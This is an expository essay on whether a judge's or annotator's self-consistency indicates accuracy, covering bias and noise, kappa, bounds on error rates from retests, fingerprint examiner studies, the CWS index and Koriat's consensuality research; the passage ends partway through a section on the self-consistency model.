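# Can an Annotator's Self-Consistency Stand In for the Accuracy of Their Judgments?

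## Consistency, accuracy and the missing answer key

People who label data, read medical scans, compare fingerprints or forecast events mostly work on cases where nobody has the correct answer. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that if someone had it, nobody would need the annotation. Anyone who relies on these judges has to decide which of them to trust from signals that need no answer key: whether a judge repeats an answer when asked again, how confident the judge is, whether other judges agree, and how well the judge predicts the others' answers. How closely these signals track correctness is a question for epistemology and for psychometrics, the statistics of mental measurement.

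Suppose an annotator marks each of 100 online comments as offensive or acceptable. Two weeks later she labels the same comments in a different order, and 92 of her labels match the earlier ones. This suggests that she applies some rule consistently, but it doesn't show whether the rule picks out the offensive comments. An annotator who marked every comment containing a swear word as offensive, and accepted every politely worded slur, would match herself on all 100.

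The 92 per cent measures self-consistency, also called test-retest or intra-rater consistency, which is how often a judge gives the same answer to the same case on separate occasions. Peer agreement, or inter-rater agreement, is how often different judges give the same answer to the same case. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) measured both by having 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The crowdworkers matched their own earlier labels 74.2 per cent of the time and one another's 66.7 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so ordinary texts would probably give higher figures.

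Few language technology researchers check annotators' self-consistency. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported it. When Harvey and colleagues asked experienced annotators about it, one replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

Ground truth is the correct answer to a case, established independently of the judgments under assessment. In practice, it is often only partly independent. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, observe that ground truth data usually relies on humans, and the "gold" labels against which managers test annotators are often just the labels of experts. Partial knowledge can still be enough to catch a mistake. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a tree labelled as a strawberry. One can tell that the label is wrong without knowing the tree's species.

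In psychometrics, an annotator's consistency is a matter of reliability, which is how reproducible a measurement is, and her correctness is a matter of validity, which is how well the measurement tracks what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) describes someone using a bathroom scale to measure height. Averaging repeated readings makes the measurement more reliable, but the scale still measures weight. Validity does depend on reliability, because a measurement that fluctuates wildly cannot track anything well, so an annotator's repeat agreement limits how accurate her judgments can be.

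Researchers who report self-consistency usually present it only as evidence of reliability. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and rated some pairs again after a long delay, in reversed order. Their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, which the paper describes as high within-annotator stability. The researchers also included pairs of identical responses as gold items, which are cases with a known answer. Only these pairs tested whether a rating was correct.

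### Error that repeats and error that varies

When a judge repeats a judgment, bias is the error that recurs in the same direction, and noise is the error that varies. For numerical judgments, the two combine in a simple equation. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this equation completely trivial and yet extremely important.

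Suppose the truth is *t* and a judge answers *t* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is the judge's bias and *e* is a random slip that averages zero over many repetitions. The error is *b* + *e*, and its square is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². Averaged over repetitions, the middle term vanishes because the slips cancel. What remains is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise stands for the standard deviation of the slips.

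Suppose Judge A has no bias and a noise of 10, so A's mean squared error is 0 + 100 = 100. Judge B has a bias of 12 and a noise of 2, so B's mean squared error is 144 + 4 = 148. B is much more consistent than A but less accurate.

A retest would heavily favour B, so an employer who relied on it would hire B. When a judge answers the same case twice, both answers contain the same bias, so the difference between them comes only from the two slips. A's repeated answers would typically differ by about 14 points and B's by less than 3.

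Consistency still matters, because between two judges with equal bias, the steadier one is always more accurate. Even with unequal biases, B would be more accurate than A if B's bias were below about 9.8, the square root of 96. Inferring accuracy from consistency therefore requires an assumption about how large the judges' biases are compared with their noise. Retesting measures only the noise, so the biases have to be estimated another way.

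In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the same point with a shooting arcade, where one team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye. A spectator could predict with some confidence where the team's next shot will land. Similarly, a judge's self-consistency is good evidence of what their next answer will be.

A known bias is also easy to correct. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, considers an examiner who always marks essays two points lower than a colleague. Adding two points to that examiner's marks puts both sets on the same scale. But the comparison shows only that the examiners differ by two points, not which of them is too severe or whether both are.

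Classical test theory uses the word "true" in a way that can mislead here. It splits a score into a "true" part and an error part, and *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (National Research Council, 1991) defines the true part as whatever stays the same across equivalent tests. By that definition, judge B's habitual 12 points are part of the true score. A claim that 90 per cent of the variation in a set of ratings is "true" variation therefore means only that 90 per cent of it repeats.

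Real biases are less uniform than a constant 12. A judge may overrate one sort of case and underrate another, so that the errors cancel on average but recur whenever the judge sees the same case again. The equation then holds for each case separately. Labels have no numerical distance to square, but their errors can still be divided into consistent and varying ones. An annotator who goes by swear words makes the same mistakes every time, while a tired one makes different mistakes on different days.

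### How much agreement chance produces

The annotator's 92 matches may not even show a steady rule, because people who answer at random also match quite often. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes two hypothetical people who label photographs by each rolling a die and answering "guitar" only on a six. They agree 72 per cent of the time (5/6 × 5/6 + 1/6 × 1/6).

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio illustrate it with two coders who sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

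| | Coder A: statement | Coder A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Coder B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The coders agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, an observed agreement of 0.70. To find the agreement that chance would produce, suppose each coder kept the same overall proportions but assigned labels blindly. Both would say "statement" 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the time and both would say "request" 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the time, which makes 0.54 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was attainable:

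kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 is what blind labelling would give.

The same arithmetic applies to one person's two passes. If the annotator marked half the comments as offensive each time, chance alone would produce 50 matches, and her 92 matches would give a kappa of 0.84. If she marked only five as offensive each time, chance would produce 90.5 matches, and her kappa would fall to 0.16. She would have marked just one comment as offensive both times.

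However, a low kappa on such a lopsided batch does not prove that she was guessing. One of the tables in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* combines high observed agreement with a negative kappa, and in the simulations in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* the effect becomes evident once one category covers more than about 60 per cent of cases. Stemler warns against comparing kappas between studies whose categories have different base rates. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) preferred plain percentages for their main results because, they argued, a realistic correction needs a model of the randomness in an examiner's decisions. The safest practice is probably to publish the whole table. Kappa also corrects only for chance agreement, so the annotator who goes by swear words would score a perfect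 1 against herself, and so would two annotators who shared her rule against each other.

### Hidden, late and disputed truth

An answer key can be missing because the correct answer exists but is unknown. Two fingerprints either came from the same finger or did not, but an examiner working on a crime cannot look up the answer. Researchers can build test cases whose answers they know, as Ulery and colleagues did with prints collected under controlled conditions. They can then measure how well self-consistency predicts accuracy, though the result applies to real casework only to the extent that the test resembles it.

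We can check a forecast's accuracy only once we know the outcome, so nobody can score a forecast of next year's inflation today. In the meantime, a forecaster who moves from 60 to 70 per cent because of new information is not being inconsistent. A fair test of noise therefore has to repeat the question before anything relevant has changed.

The hardest cases are those where people dispute whether there is a truth at all, such as whether a joke is funny, whether a comment is offensive, or which of two values should give way. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied a task with no answer key by design. One expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The reader did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries repeated fairly well, with kappas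 of 0.47 to 0.73, but the functions repeated poorly, at 0.17 to 0.29. Three language models repeated their own function labels with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. Part of the difference comes from timing, since the models' runs were almost simultaneous. Even a fair comparison would not show that the models were more accurate, because on Shvets's account the reader imposes the functions and there is no fact for a label to match.

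"Accuracy" can still have a meaning in such cases, provided someone defines it. It might mean following the instructions. If the guidelines count slurs as offensive, an annotator who labels a slur inoffensive has made a mistake, even if the guidelines are bad. Harvey and colleagues use "error" only for this kind of mistake. They distinguish it from ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the answer, impossibility, where the data do not settle it, and subjectivity, where the answer depends on the annotator's own values. They add a fifth problem, identity, for labels that come from the wrong sort of annotator, such as an AI system standing in for people whose preferences a survey was meant to collect.

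Accuracy might instead mean agreement with a reference group. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes a statistic called cross-replication reliability, which compares the labels of two pools of raters and corrects for chance much as kappa does. When one pool consists of experts, the blog treats the result as a measure of validity. The arithmetic is sound, but this interpretation needs a separate argument that the experts have authority over the question. That argument may be hard to make when the question is whether a comment is offensive. It is easier to ask whether most adults in a given country would find the comment offensive, which is a matter of fact that a large enough survey could settle.

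Finally, accuracy might mean fidelity to the annotator's own settled opinion. Self-consistency is then almost part of accuracy, because a label that the annotator reverses two weeks later either misstated her opinion or recorded one she no longer holds. Drawing on a similar idea, Abercrombie and colleagues propose that annotators who are consistent with themselves but disagree with one another are expressing different perspectives, while annotators who contradict themselves are facing an ambiguous or difficult item. Their test did not support this. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and the categories had no significant relation to the measured agreement (p = 0.26). But the two researchers agreed so little in their sorting, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, that the test is weak evidence for or against the proposal.

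A single judgment can involve both a question that has a true answer and one that doesn't. Fingerprint examiners decide whether two prints match, which is a matter of fact, but they also decide whether a smudged print contains enough detail to justify any conclusion. The second question has no true answer to check against, so Ulery and colleagues use the examiners' collective judgment instead.

### Comparing judges and comparing answers

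"Does consistency indicate accuracy?" can mean two different questions. The first is whether more consistent judges are more accurate. The second is whether an answer that someone gives every time is more likely to be right than an answer that the same person gives only some of the time. The two questions are easy to confuse, and they can have opposite answers in the same data.

A hypothetical judge knows the answers to 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and guesses at the other 30, getting about 85 right in total. On a second pass, the judge repeats the 70 known answers and about half the guesses. Of these 85 repeated answers, 77.5 on average are correct, or 91 per cent. On the 15 cases where the judge switched, only 50 per cent of the first answers are correct. Repetition is therefore a good guide to which of this judge's answers to believe. But a colleague who says yes to everything, in a batch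 where half the correct answers are yes, is more self-consistent than the judge (100 per cent against 85) and less accurate (50 per cent against 85).

Repeated answers are not always more accurate than answers that change, either. If the judge held firm but false beliefs about 50 of the 70 "known" cases, only 32 per cent of the repeated answers would be right, and the answers that changed would be more likely to be correct. This can happen with wicked cases, which most judges get wrong.

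In the fingerprint study, examiners repeated correct identifications far more often than they repeated false exclusions, which are wrong decisions that two prints from the same finger came from different fingers. Seventy-two examiners each received 25 pairs of prints that they had judged about seven months before, without being told so. They had originally made 226 false exclusions and repeated 68 of them, or 30.1 per cent, whereas they repeated 89.1 per cent of their correct identifications. Of all first decisions on same-finger pairs that were not false exclusions, 97.0 per cent did not become false exclusions on the retest, but this figure includes verdicts of "inconclusive". Most of the false exclusions that examiners changed were still not corrected, since 97 of the 226 became "inconclusive" and only 47 became correct identifications.

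These figures pool all 72 examiners, and they would look much the same whether or not the more consistent examiners were also more accurate. The examiners did differ in accuracy, with some making far more false exclusions than others. This is largely why Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner, judging the same prints independently, would have caught 81 per cent of the false exclusions, while the original examiners caught 69.9 per cent of their own.

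## What repeating one's own answers can show

If a radiologist reads the same scan twice and reports a tumour only once, one of the two readings must be wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. Repeated answers therefore put a minimum and a maximum on a judge's error rate, even without an answer key.

### What changed answers prove

Suppose a judge answers a batch of yes-or-no questions twice and changes a share *D* of the answers. On each question where the answer changed, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. On each question where it stayed the same, both answers are right or both are wrong. At best, the judge was right on all the unchanged questions, so half the answers to the changed questions are the only errors, and the average error rate over the two passes is *D*/2. At worst, the judge was wrong on all the unchanged questions too, which adds 1 − *D*. So

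*D*/2 ≤ average error rate ≤ 1 − *D*/2.

A judge who changes 18 per cent of the answers has an average error rate between 9 and 91 per cent. For the annotator who changed 8 of her 100 labels, the range is 4 to 96 per cent.

These limits hold however the judge arrives at the answers, but they apply only to the average error rate of the two passes. A judge who made 18 mistakes in 100 answers on the first pass and corrected them all on the second would have error rates of 18 per cent and zero. If a question has more than two possible answers, two conflicting answers can both be wrong, so the maximum rises to 100 per cent, while the minimum stays at *D*/2. The crowdworkers in Abercrombie and colleagues' retest changed 25.8 per cent of their labels. If each text had one correct label, at least 12.9 per cent of the labels across both passes were wrong.

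An extra assumption narrows the range a little. Suppose the second answer is a fresh attempt that owes nothing to the first, and that the judge has the same probability *e* of getting any question wrong. The two answers differ if the first is wrong and the second right, or the other way round. Each of these has probability *e*(1 − *e*), so

*D* = 2*e*(1 − *e*), which gives *e* = (1 ± √(1 − 2*D*))/2.

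With *D* at 18 per cent, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, and the error rate is either 10 or 90 per cent.

Judges find some questions harder than others, so *e* can vary from question to question. *D* is then twice the average of *e* minus twice the average of *e*². Because the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, a judge with a given average error rate changes fewer answers when difficulty varies than when it is uniform. The judge's average error rate can therefore lie anywhere between the two solutions, from 10 to 90 per cent.

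| Answers changed | Possible error rate, no assumptions | Possible error rate, independent repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 8% | 4% to 96% | 4.2% to 95.8% |
| 18% | 9% to 91% | 10% to 90% |
| 32% | 16% to 84% | 20% to 80% |
| 42% | 21% to 79% | 30% to 70% |
| 50% | 25% to 75% | 50% |

An annotator who gives different answers to the same question must have made some errors, but the range of possible accuracy is widest for the most consistent annotators. Someone who makes fresh attempts and changes half the answers is no more accurate than a coin toss, while someone who changes none could be right about everything or wrong about everything.

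Each range is symmetrical around 50 per cent because swapping every "yes" and "no" in both passes would leave the judge's consistency unchanged but make every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. Retest data alone therefore cannot distinguish a judge from one who gives the opposite answer every time. More repeats don't help, since even a thousand would show how often the judge says yes to each question but not whether yes is correct.

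A useful maximum requires an assumption about the judge. Suppose that on every question the judge is at least as likely to be right as wrong. Then *e* is never above one half, 2*e*(1 − *e*) is never smaller than *e*, and the average error rate cannot exceed *D*. Under this assumption, the judge who changes 18 per cent of the answers has an error rate between 10 and 18 per cent. The hypothetical judge who knew 70 answers out of 100 and guessed at the other 30 has the highest error rate possible for their *D*, with 15 per cent of answers changed and 15 per cent wrong.

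This is a large improvement on 10 to 90 per cent, and it comes entirely from the assumption that there are no questions on which this judge tends to be wrong. Being right on most questions isn't enough, because a judge with firm false beliefs about a tenth of the batch repeats those errors every time, and they add nothing to *D*.

All these figures also treat *D* as known exactly. If a judge changes 18 of 100 answers, the long-run rate of change could easily be anywhere from 11 to 25 per cent.

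### A ceiling for ratings

When judges give ratings or estimates instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers usually measure reliability as the correlation between a judge's two passes, and validity as the correlation between the judge's ratings and the correct values. Reliability again sets a maximum for validity.

Write each rating as *T* + *E*, where *T* is the part that the judge would repeat and *E* is a slip unrelated to *T*, to the correct value, or to the slip on the other occasion. The two passes have only *T* in common, so the correlation between them equals the share of the ratings' variance that comes from *T*. The correct values can be correlated only with *T*, because the slips are random. It follows that

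validity = (correlation of *T* with the correct values) × √reliability.

No correlation exceeds 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. A judge with a reliability of 0.81 can have a validity of at most 0.90, and a judge with a reliability of 0.49 can have a validity of at most 0.70. Validity can be higher than reliability because a retest compares two ratings that both contain slips, while validity compares one such rating with the correct value.

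Reliability sets no corresponding minimum for validity. If the judge's settled opinion *T* is unrelated to the correct values, validity is zero however high the reliability, and if *T* tends to be high when the correct values are low, validity is negative. Even a validity of 0.90 would not show that the ratings were close to the correct values, because adding 12 points to every rating leaves all the correlations unchanged.

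### How consistent professionals are

Ashton (2000) reviewed the studies in which professionals had judged the same cases twice, keeping only those whose task reasonably resembled the professionals' everyday work. Most of these studies came from medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. They varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called existing knowledge of how consistently professionals repeat their judgments "quite meager".

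Ashton's averages can be compared with evidence on accuracy. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) combined 31 studies that compared people's judgments with an outcome or another criterion. To allow for the judges' unreliability, it used Ashton's average retest correlations, which were 0.78 across all fields and 0.73 in medicine. The square-root rule turns these into ceilings of about 0.88 and 0.85. In the ten medical tasks in the meta-analysis, the average correlation between judgments and the criterion was only 0.40, or 0.53 after corrections for unreliable measurement.

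The comparison is rough, because the retest averages and the accuracy figures mostly come from different judges, and some of the criteria were only another physician's opinion. But the gap between 0.85 and 0.40 is too large for these details to explain, and it suggests that inconsistency was far from the professionals' only problem.

The rest of the gap need not be the professionals' fault. The lens model, the framework that these studies share, describes a judge who infers something unseen from visible cues, such as a patient's remaining months of life from features of a biopsy slide. Apart from a remainder that is usually small, Kaufmann and colleagues write the judge's accuracy as a product:

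accuracy = knowledge × consistency × predictability.

Predictability is how well someone could forecast the outcome by weighting the cues in the best way. Knowledge is how closely the judge's weighting resembles the best one. Consistency is how closely the judge's answers follow a fixed weighting of the cues. It differs slightly from self-consistency, because a judge who applied a complicated rule identically every time would pass any retest but would not fit a simple weighting perfectly.

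Suppose a judge's knowledge is 0.6, their consistency is 0.8 and the task's predictability is 0.8. The judge's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.38. Perfect consistency would raise it only to 0.48. If the judge's knowledge were zero, their accuracy would be zero even with perfect consistency.

Researchers can estimate roughly how much perfect consistency would improve real judges' accuracy by using a procedure known as bootstrapping. They fit a formula to a judge's past judgments and then use it in place of the judge on new cases. The formula weights the cues as the judge does on average, but applies the same weights every time. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, earlier meta-analyses found that the formulas were generally only slightly more accurate than the judges, although the advantage was larger when Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for measurement error. The formula leaves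 out any knowledge that a weighted sum cannot express, so the comparison may understate how much inconsistency reduces accuracy. Still, it seems that judges who became perfectly consistent would keep a large part of their errors.

### Repeating an answer from memory

Judges sometimes repeat an answer because they remember it. Suppose a judge has a 20 per cent chance of error on every case. Two independent attempts would differ on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of cases. If the judge remembers and repeats half of the earlier answers, only 16 per cent would differ.

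The minimum error rate of *D*/2 then falls from 16 to 8 per cent, which is still correct but less informative. The maximum for a judge who is never more likely to be wrong than right becomes incorrect, because it is 16 per cent and the real error rate is 20. Memory also distorts reliability estimates for ratings. A slip that the judge remembers and repeats looks like part of the judge's settled opinion, which raises the measured reliability and the ceiling on validity without changing the validity itself.

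Researchers usually wait before repeating cases, so that judges are less likely to remember their earlier answers. Ashton separated studies that repeated cases within one session from studies that repeated the task between a few days and several months later, and found that average reliability differed between the two groups. Researchers also shuffle the cases or, as in the fingerprint study, don't tell the judges that they have seen them before. Even then, a judge may recognise a memorable case, such as an unusual scan, after a year.

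Waiting also gives the judge time to learn, so a changed answer may be a correction rather than a random slip. The minimum of *D*/2 still holds, because one of two conflicting answers is wrong whatever caused the change. But the ranges no longer hold, because they assume independent attempts with a constant error rate.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Percentage agreement has an embarrassing winner, the judge who gives every case the same answer. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index in 2003 that denies this judge the prize. They called it CWS, after themselves and the statistician William Cochran, who had earlier suggested a similar ratio for comparing measuring instruments. As Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, explain it, an expert has to respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones.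 A judge can easily achieve either of these by giving up the other. The index therefore divides discrimination by inconsistency:

CWS = variance between cases / variance within repeats of a case.

Suppose four people estimate the weights of the same four sheep by eye, then do it again a month later. The sheep weigh 20, 40, 60 and 80 kilograms, but nobody has put them on a scale.

| Judge | 20 kg sheep | 40 kg sheep | 60 kg sheep | 80 kg sheep | Variance between sheep | Variance within repeats | CWS | Average error |
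|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 15, 25 | 45, 35 | 55, 65 | 85, 75 | 1,333 | 50 | 26.7 | 5 kg |
| Always says 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 20 kg |
| Erratic | 50, 70 | 60, 40 | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 133 | 200 | 0.7 | 25 kg |
| Goes by the fleece | 82, 78 | 18, 22 | 62, 58 | 38, 42 | 1,333 | 8 | 166.7 | 30.5 kg |

The skilled judge's variance within repeats is half the squared difference between the two estimates for each sheep, averaged across the sheep. Every difference is 10, so this variance is 50. The variance between sheep is calculated from the average of each pair of estimates. These averages are 20, 40, 60 and 80. They differ from their mean of 50 by −30, −10, 10 and 30, and the squares of those differences add up to 2,000. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of sheep, and multiplying by 2, because each average is based on two estimates,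 gives 1,333. The ratio of the variance between sheep to the variance within repeats is 1,333/50, or 26.7.

Multiplying by 2 gives the index a baseline of 1. If a judge's answers were pure noise, their estimates for different sheep would differ about as much as their repeated estimates for the same sheep, and the ratio would be close to 1. The erratic judge's 0.7 is what one would expect from someone who could not tell the sheep apart. The index is the same as the F-ratio from the analysis of variance.

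A judge who always says 50 is perfectly self-consistent, but their score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If their answers varied slightly at random, the score would be about 1.

The calculation doesn't use the real weights, so the average errors in the last column don't affect the scores. The judge who assumes that sheep with thicker fleeces weigh more has by far the highest score and also the largest average error.

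With two repeats per case, the index turns out to be a familiar quantity on a different scale. If *r* is the intraclass correlation, a version of the retest correlation that also counts an overall shift between the passes as disagreement, then

CWS = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*).

The skilled judge's CWS of 26.7 corresponds to a correlation of 0.93, and a correlation of 0.81 corresponds to a CWS of about 9.5. Ranking judges by CWS therefore gives the same order as ranking them by this correlation. CWS improves on percentage agreement because it takes account of discrimination, but it has the same limits as other measures of reliability. A high score raises the maximum validity a judge's answers could have without guaranteeing any minimum.

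Scores are also comparable only between people who judge the same cases. If the four sheep weighed 47, 49, 51 and 53 kilograms, and the skilled judge made the same errors of 5 kilograms either way, the score would drop from 26.7 to 0.3. The judge would be just as accurate, but the sheep would differ much less in weight.

### Tests where the answers were known

CWS should agree with accuracy on tasks that have an answer key if it is to help on tasks that lack one. Weiss and colleagues tested this with mental arithmetic and golf.

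In the first experiment, 20 students added or multiplied pairs of numbers in their heads. They worked through 64 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, then repeated them all in a new random order, for a total of 768 answers each. Addition problems stayed on the screen for three seconds and multiplication problems for five, which was too short for most exact calculation, so the students had to estimate. They earned a bonus for answers within 5 per cent of the correct one.

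The researchers then ranked the students by CWS and by the average distance of their answers from the correct ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.46, or 0.50 without one student whose CWS was much higher than anyone else's. (A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.) With only 20 students, the real correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.75.

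The index agreed much better with another measure of accuracy. When the researchers ranked the students by the correlation between their answers and the correct answers, the match with the CWS ranking was 0.86. This is to be expected from the algebra, since reliability limits how well a judge's answers can correlate with the truth but does not measure whether they are all too high. Weiss and colleagues note that a correlation can miss systematic errors.

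One of the most accurate students scored between 3.2 and 41.1 on the six kinds of problem, and one of the least accurate scored between 1.0 and 2.4. The less accurate student's answers to different problems sometimes varied no more than repeated answers to the same problem. However, the index was poor at showing which kinds of problem were hard. The accurate student scored 16.8 on sums of two-digit numbers and 15.6 on the far harder products of three-digit numbers, probably partly because the correct products are much more spread out, which raises the score.

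The second experiment used 12 experienced golfers aged 18 to 22. Each made two rounds of 21 putts on flat artificial turf, from nine starting points between 1.2 and 1.5 metres away, and tried to stop the ball on a taped X. The researchers calculated CWS from how far the ball rolled, and accuracy from how far from the X it stopped. The golfers' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.68, but with a sample of 12, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9.

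Weiss and colleagues find this result particularly impressive because the calculation uses neither the direction of the putt nor the position of the target. A golfer who hit every ball 30 centimetres too far would not score any lower for it. Since the starting points differed by only 30 centimetres, the golfers also had little to discriminate between, and the index probably ranked them mainly by how steadily they putted. The index still did fairly well, which suggests that these golfers differed more in their steadiness than in their biases. Experienced golfers have seen thousands of their putts roll past the hole, so they would probably have corrected a habit of hitting every ball too hard.

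In both experiments, closeness to the group's average answer predicted accuracy better than CWS did, with correlations of 0.89 for golf and 0.70 for arithmetic. Another internal check tested whether each student's answers had the mathematical pattern that adding or multiplying should produce, but the students whose answers fitted the pattern best were no more accurate than the rest (a correlation of 0.05). Answers can fit the pattern of addition and still be wrong, for instance if someone always gives too much weight to the number on the left.

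### Tests without an answer key

Most of the other evidence for CWS compares it with something other than correct answers. Shanteau, Friel, Thomas and Raacke (2005) varied the number of aircraft people handled in simulated air traffic control. Weiss and colleagues report that CWS fell as the number of aircraft rose, and that it kept improving with training long after counts of accidents and other errors had stopped improving. In *Performance Evaluation of Expert Team Members*, a final report to the US Air Force, Weiss (2007) offers the explanation that experts make too few errors for an error count to separate them, whereas consistency and discrimination can always be measured.

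That would be an advantage in any job where serious mistakes are rare. But the data would look the same if the trainees had become more uniform in their habits without becoming safer, and once the error counts have levelled off, they cannot show which happened. Weiss and colleagues also say that "time through sector", the time an aircraft takes to cross the controller's airspace, eventually emerged as the best basis for the index. If researchers chose it because it behaved as expected, its agreement with training and difficulty is weaker evidence than it seems.

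Other studies test whether CWS separates experts from novices. Weiss and colleagues cite one in which professional ergonomists, judging which patients were at risk of arm and hand disorders, scored higher than ergonomics students and members of other professions who make the same judgments. This result supports the index only if one already assumes that the ergonomists are better judges. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and think it unavoidable in the early stages of research. They also warn against treating experience as expertise.

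In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009) asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in a series of flights through bad weather. The qualified pilots discriminated most between the scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent, so selecting judges by self-consistency alone would have favored the geography students. Contrary to expectation, the three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly.

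Pauley and colleagues then ran a second study with qualified pilots, adding a blocking task to make them rely less on memory. This time CWS was related to flight experience. Memory may well have spoiled the first study, but the second changed the participants as well as the procedure, so comparing the two cannot show whether it did. Neither study tested whether the pilots with high CWS scores judged the risks correctly.

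### Judging consistently by the wrong thing

The standard objection to CWS is that the judge who goes by the fleece can score well without being accurate. The annotator who goes by swear words raises the same problem. With labels of 1 and 0, her variance within repeats would be zero and her CWS score infinite. Whole professions have made a comparable mistake, judging cases for years by signs that had little to do with the outcome.

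Weiss and colleagues, who invented the CWS index, acknowledge that it "can be fooled" if a supposed expert consistently discriminates an irrelevant feature. They reply that discrimination and consistency are necessary for good judgment but not sufficient. *Who's the Best?* (2014) makes the same point in terms of measuring instruments, which need discrimination, consistency and validity to be good. CWS combines only the first two because validity requires ground truth.

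If the two properties are necessary, an employer can use CWS to reject judges but not to choose among those who remain. Rejecting the low scorers removes most of the bad judges if most of them are erratic, as the students doing hurried arithmetic may have been. But if the bad judges share a mistaken rule that seems plausible, it removes the hesitant ones and keeps those who apply the rule most rigidly. The employer cannot tell from the scores which is the case.

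Discrimination is necessary for accuracy only if the correct answers differ. If all four sheep weighed 50 kilograms, the judge who always said 50 would be right every time but would have no score. Similarly, an inspector who passes every item in a faultless batch is right each time without showing any discrimination.

Weiss and colleagues also point out that their participants had never heard of CWS. The students and golfers were trying to be accurate, and their consistency and discrimination were by-products. A judge whose pay depended on CWS would have no such reason to look at the right features. The surest way to get a high score would be to choose a conspicuous feature of the cases, even an irrelevant one, and base every judgment on it.

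Part of Weiss and colleagues' answer is to rely on people who know the subject, because they say that choosing a measure that captures what is central to the task requires domain knowledge. People can have such knowledge without knowing the correct answers. A farmer who has no scale still knows that a sheep weighs almost the same after shearing. If a judge's estimate for a sheep falls from 80 kilograms to 30 after it is shorn, the farmer learns that the judge was going by the wool, even though the farmer still doesn't know what the sheep weighs.

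## Why repeated, confident and popular answers tend to coincide

Since the 1970s, the psychologist Asher Koriat has gathered evidence that whether a judge repeats an answer, how confidently they give it and how many other judges share it largely depend on the same cause, and that this cause can favour a false answer as well as a true one. If so, an employer without an answer key who treats repetition, confidence and popularity as three independent reasons to believe an answer is overcounting the evidence.

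### Guessing words in unknown languages

The work began in 1975, when Koriat asked people to match pairs of opposites from languages they did not know with their meanings, such as *tuun* and *luk* with "deep" and "shallow". They were right 58.1 per cent of the time, somewhat better than chance, perhaps because certain sounds suggest certain meanings to everyone. They also seemed to know which of their guesses were good. Koriat's *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* reports that 54 per cent of the matches they rated as totally wild guesses were correct, compared with 66 per cent of those they thought reasonably likely to be right. It is hard to see how people could assess their guesses about a language they did not know. *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat and Adiv, 2015) compares the finding to the rationalist philosophers' view that people grasp some truths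 by intuition.

Most guesses had been right, so the correct match was usually also the popular one. Koriat therefore suspected that confidence might have been following popularity rather than correctness. To separate popularity from correctness, Koriat ran the test again in 1976 with 100 people and 85 pairs of words, including many "wicked" pairs, which most people would get wrong.

Kind cases are those that most judges get right, and wicked cases are those that most get wrong. Koriat calls them "consensually correct" and "consensually wrong." People were again more confident in correct matches than in wrong ones on the kind pairs, but they were more confident in the wrong matches on the wicked pairs. Koriat calls this the consensuality principle: confidence in an answer rises with the number of people who choose it, whether or not it is right.

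### A vote among considerations

Koriat's *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* later offered a psychological explanation. In this model, a question with two possible answers has a pool of considerations, such as reasons, memories, associations or hunches, each of which favours one answer. Someone asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia may think of Sydney's size, opera house and Olympics, and may also dimly remember a news report about politicians in Canberra.

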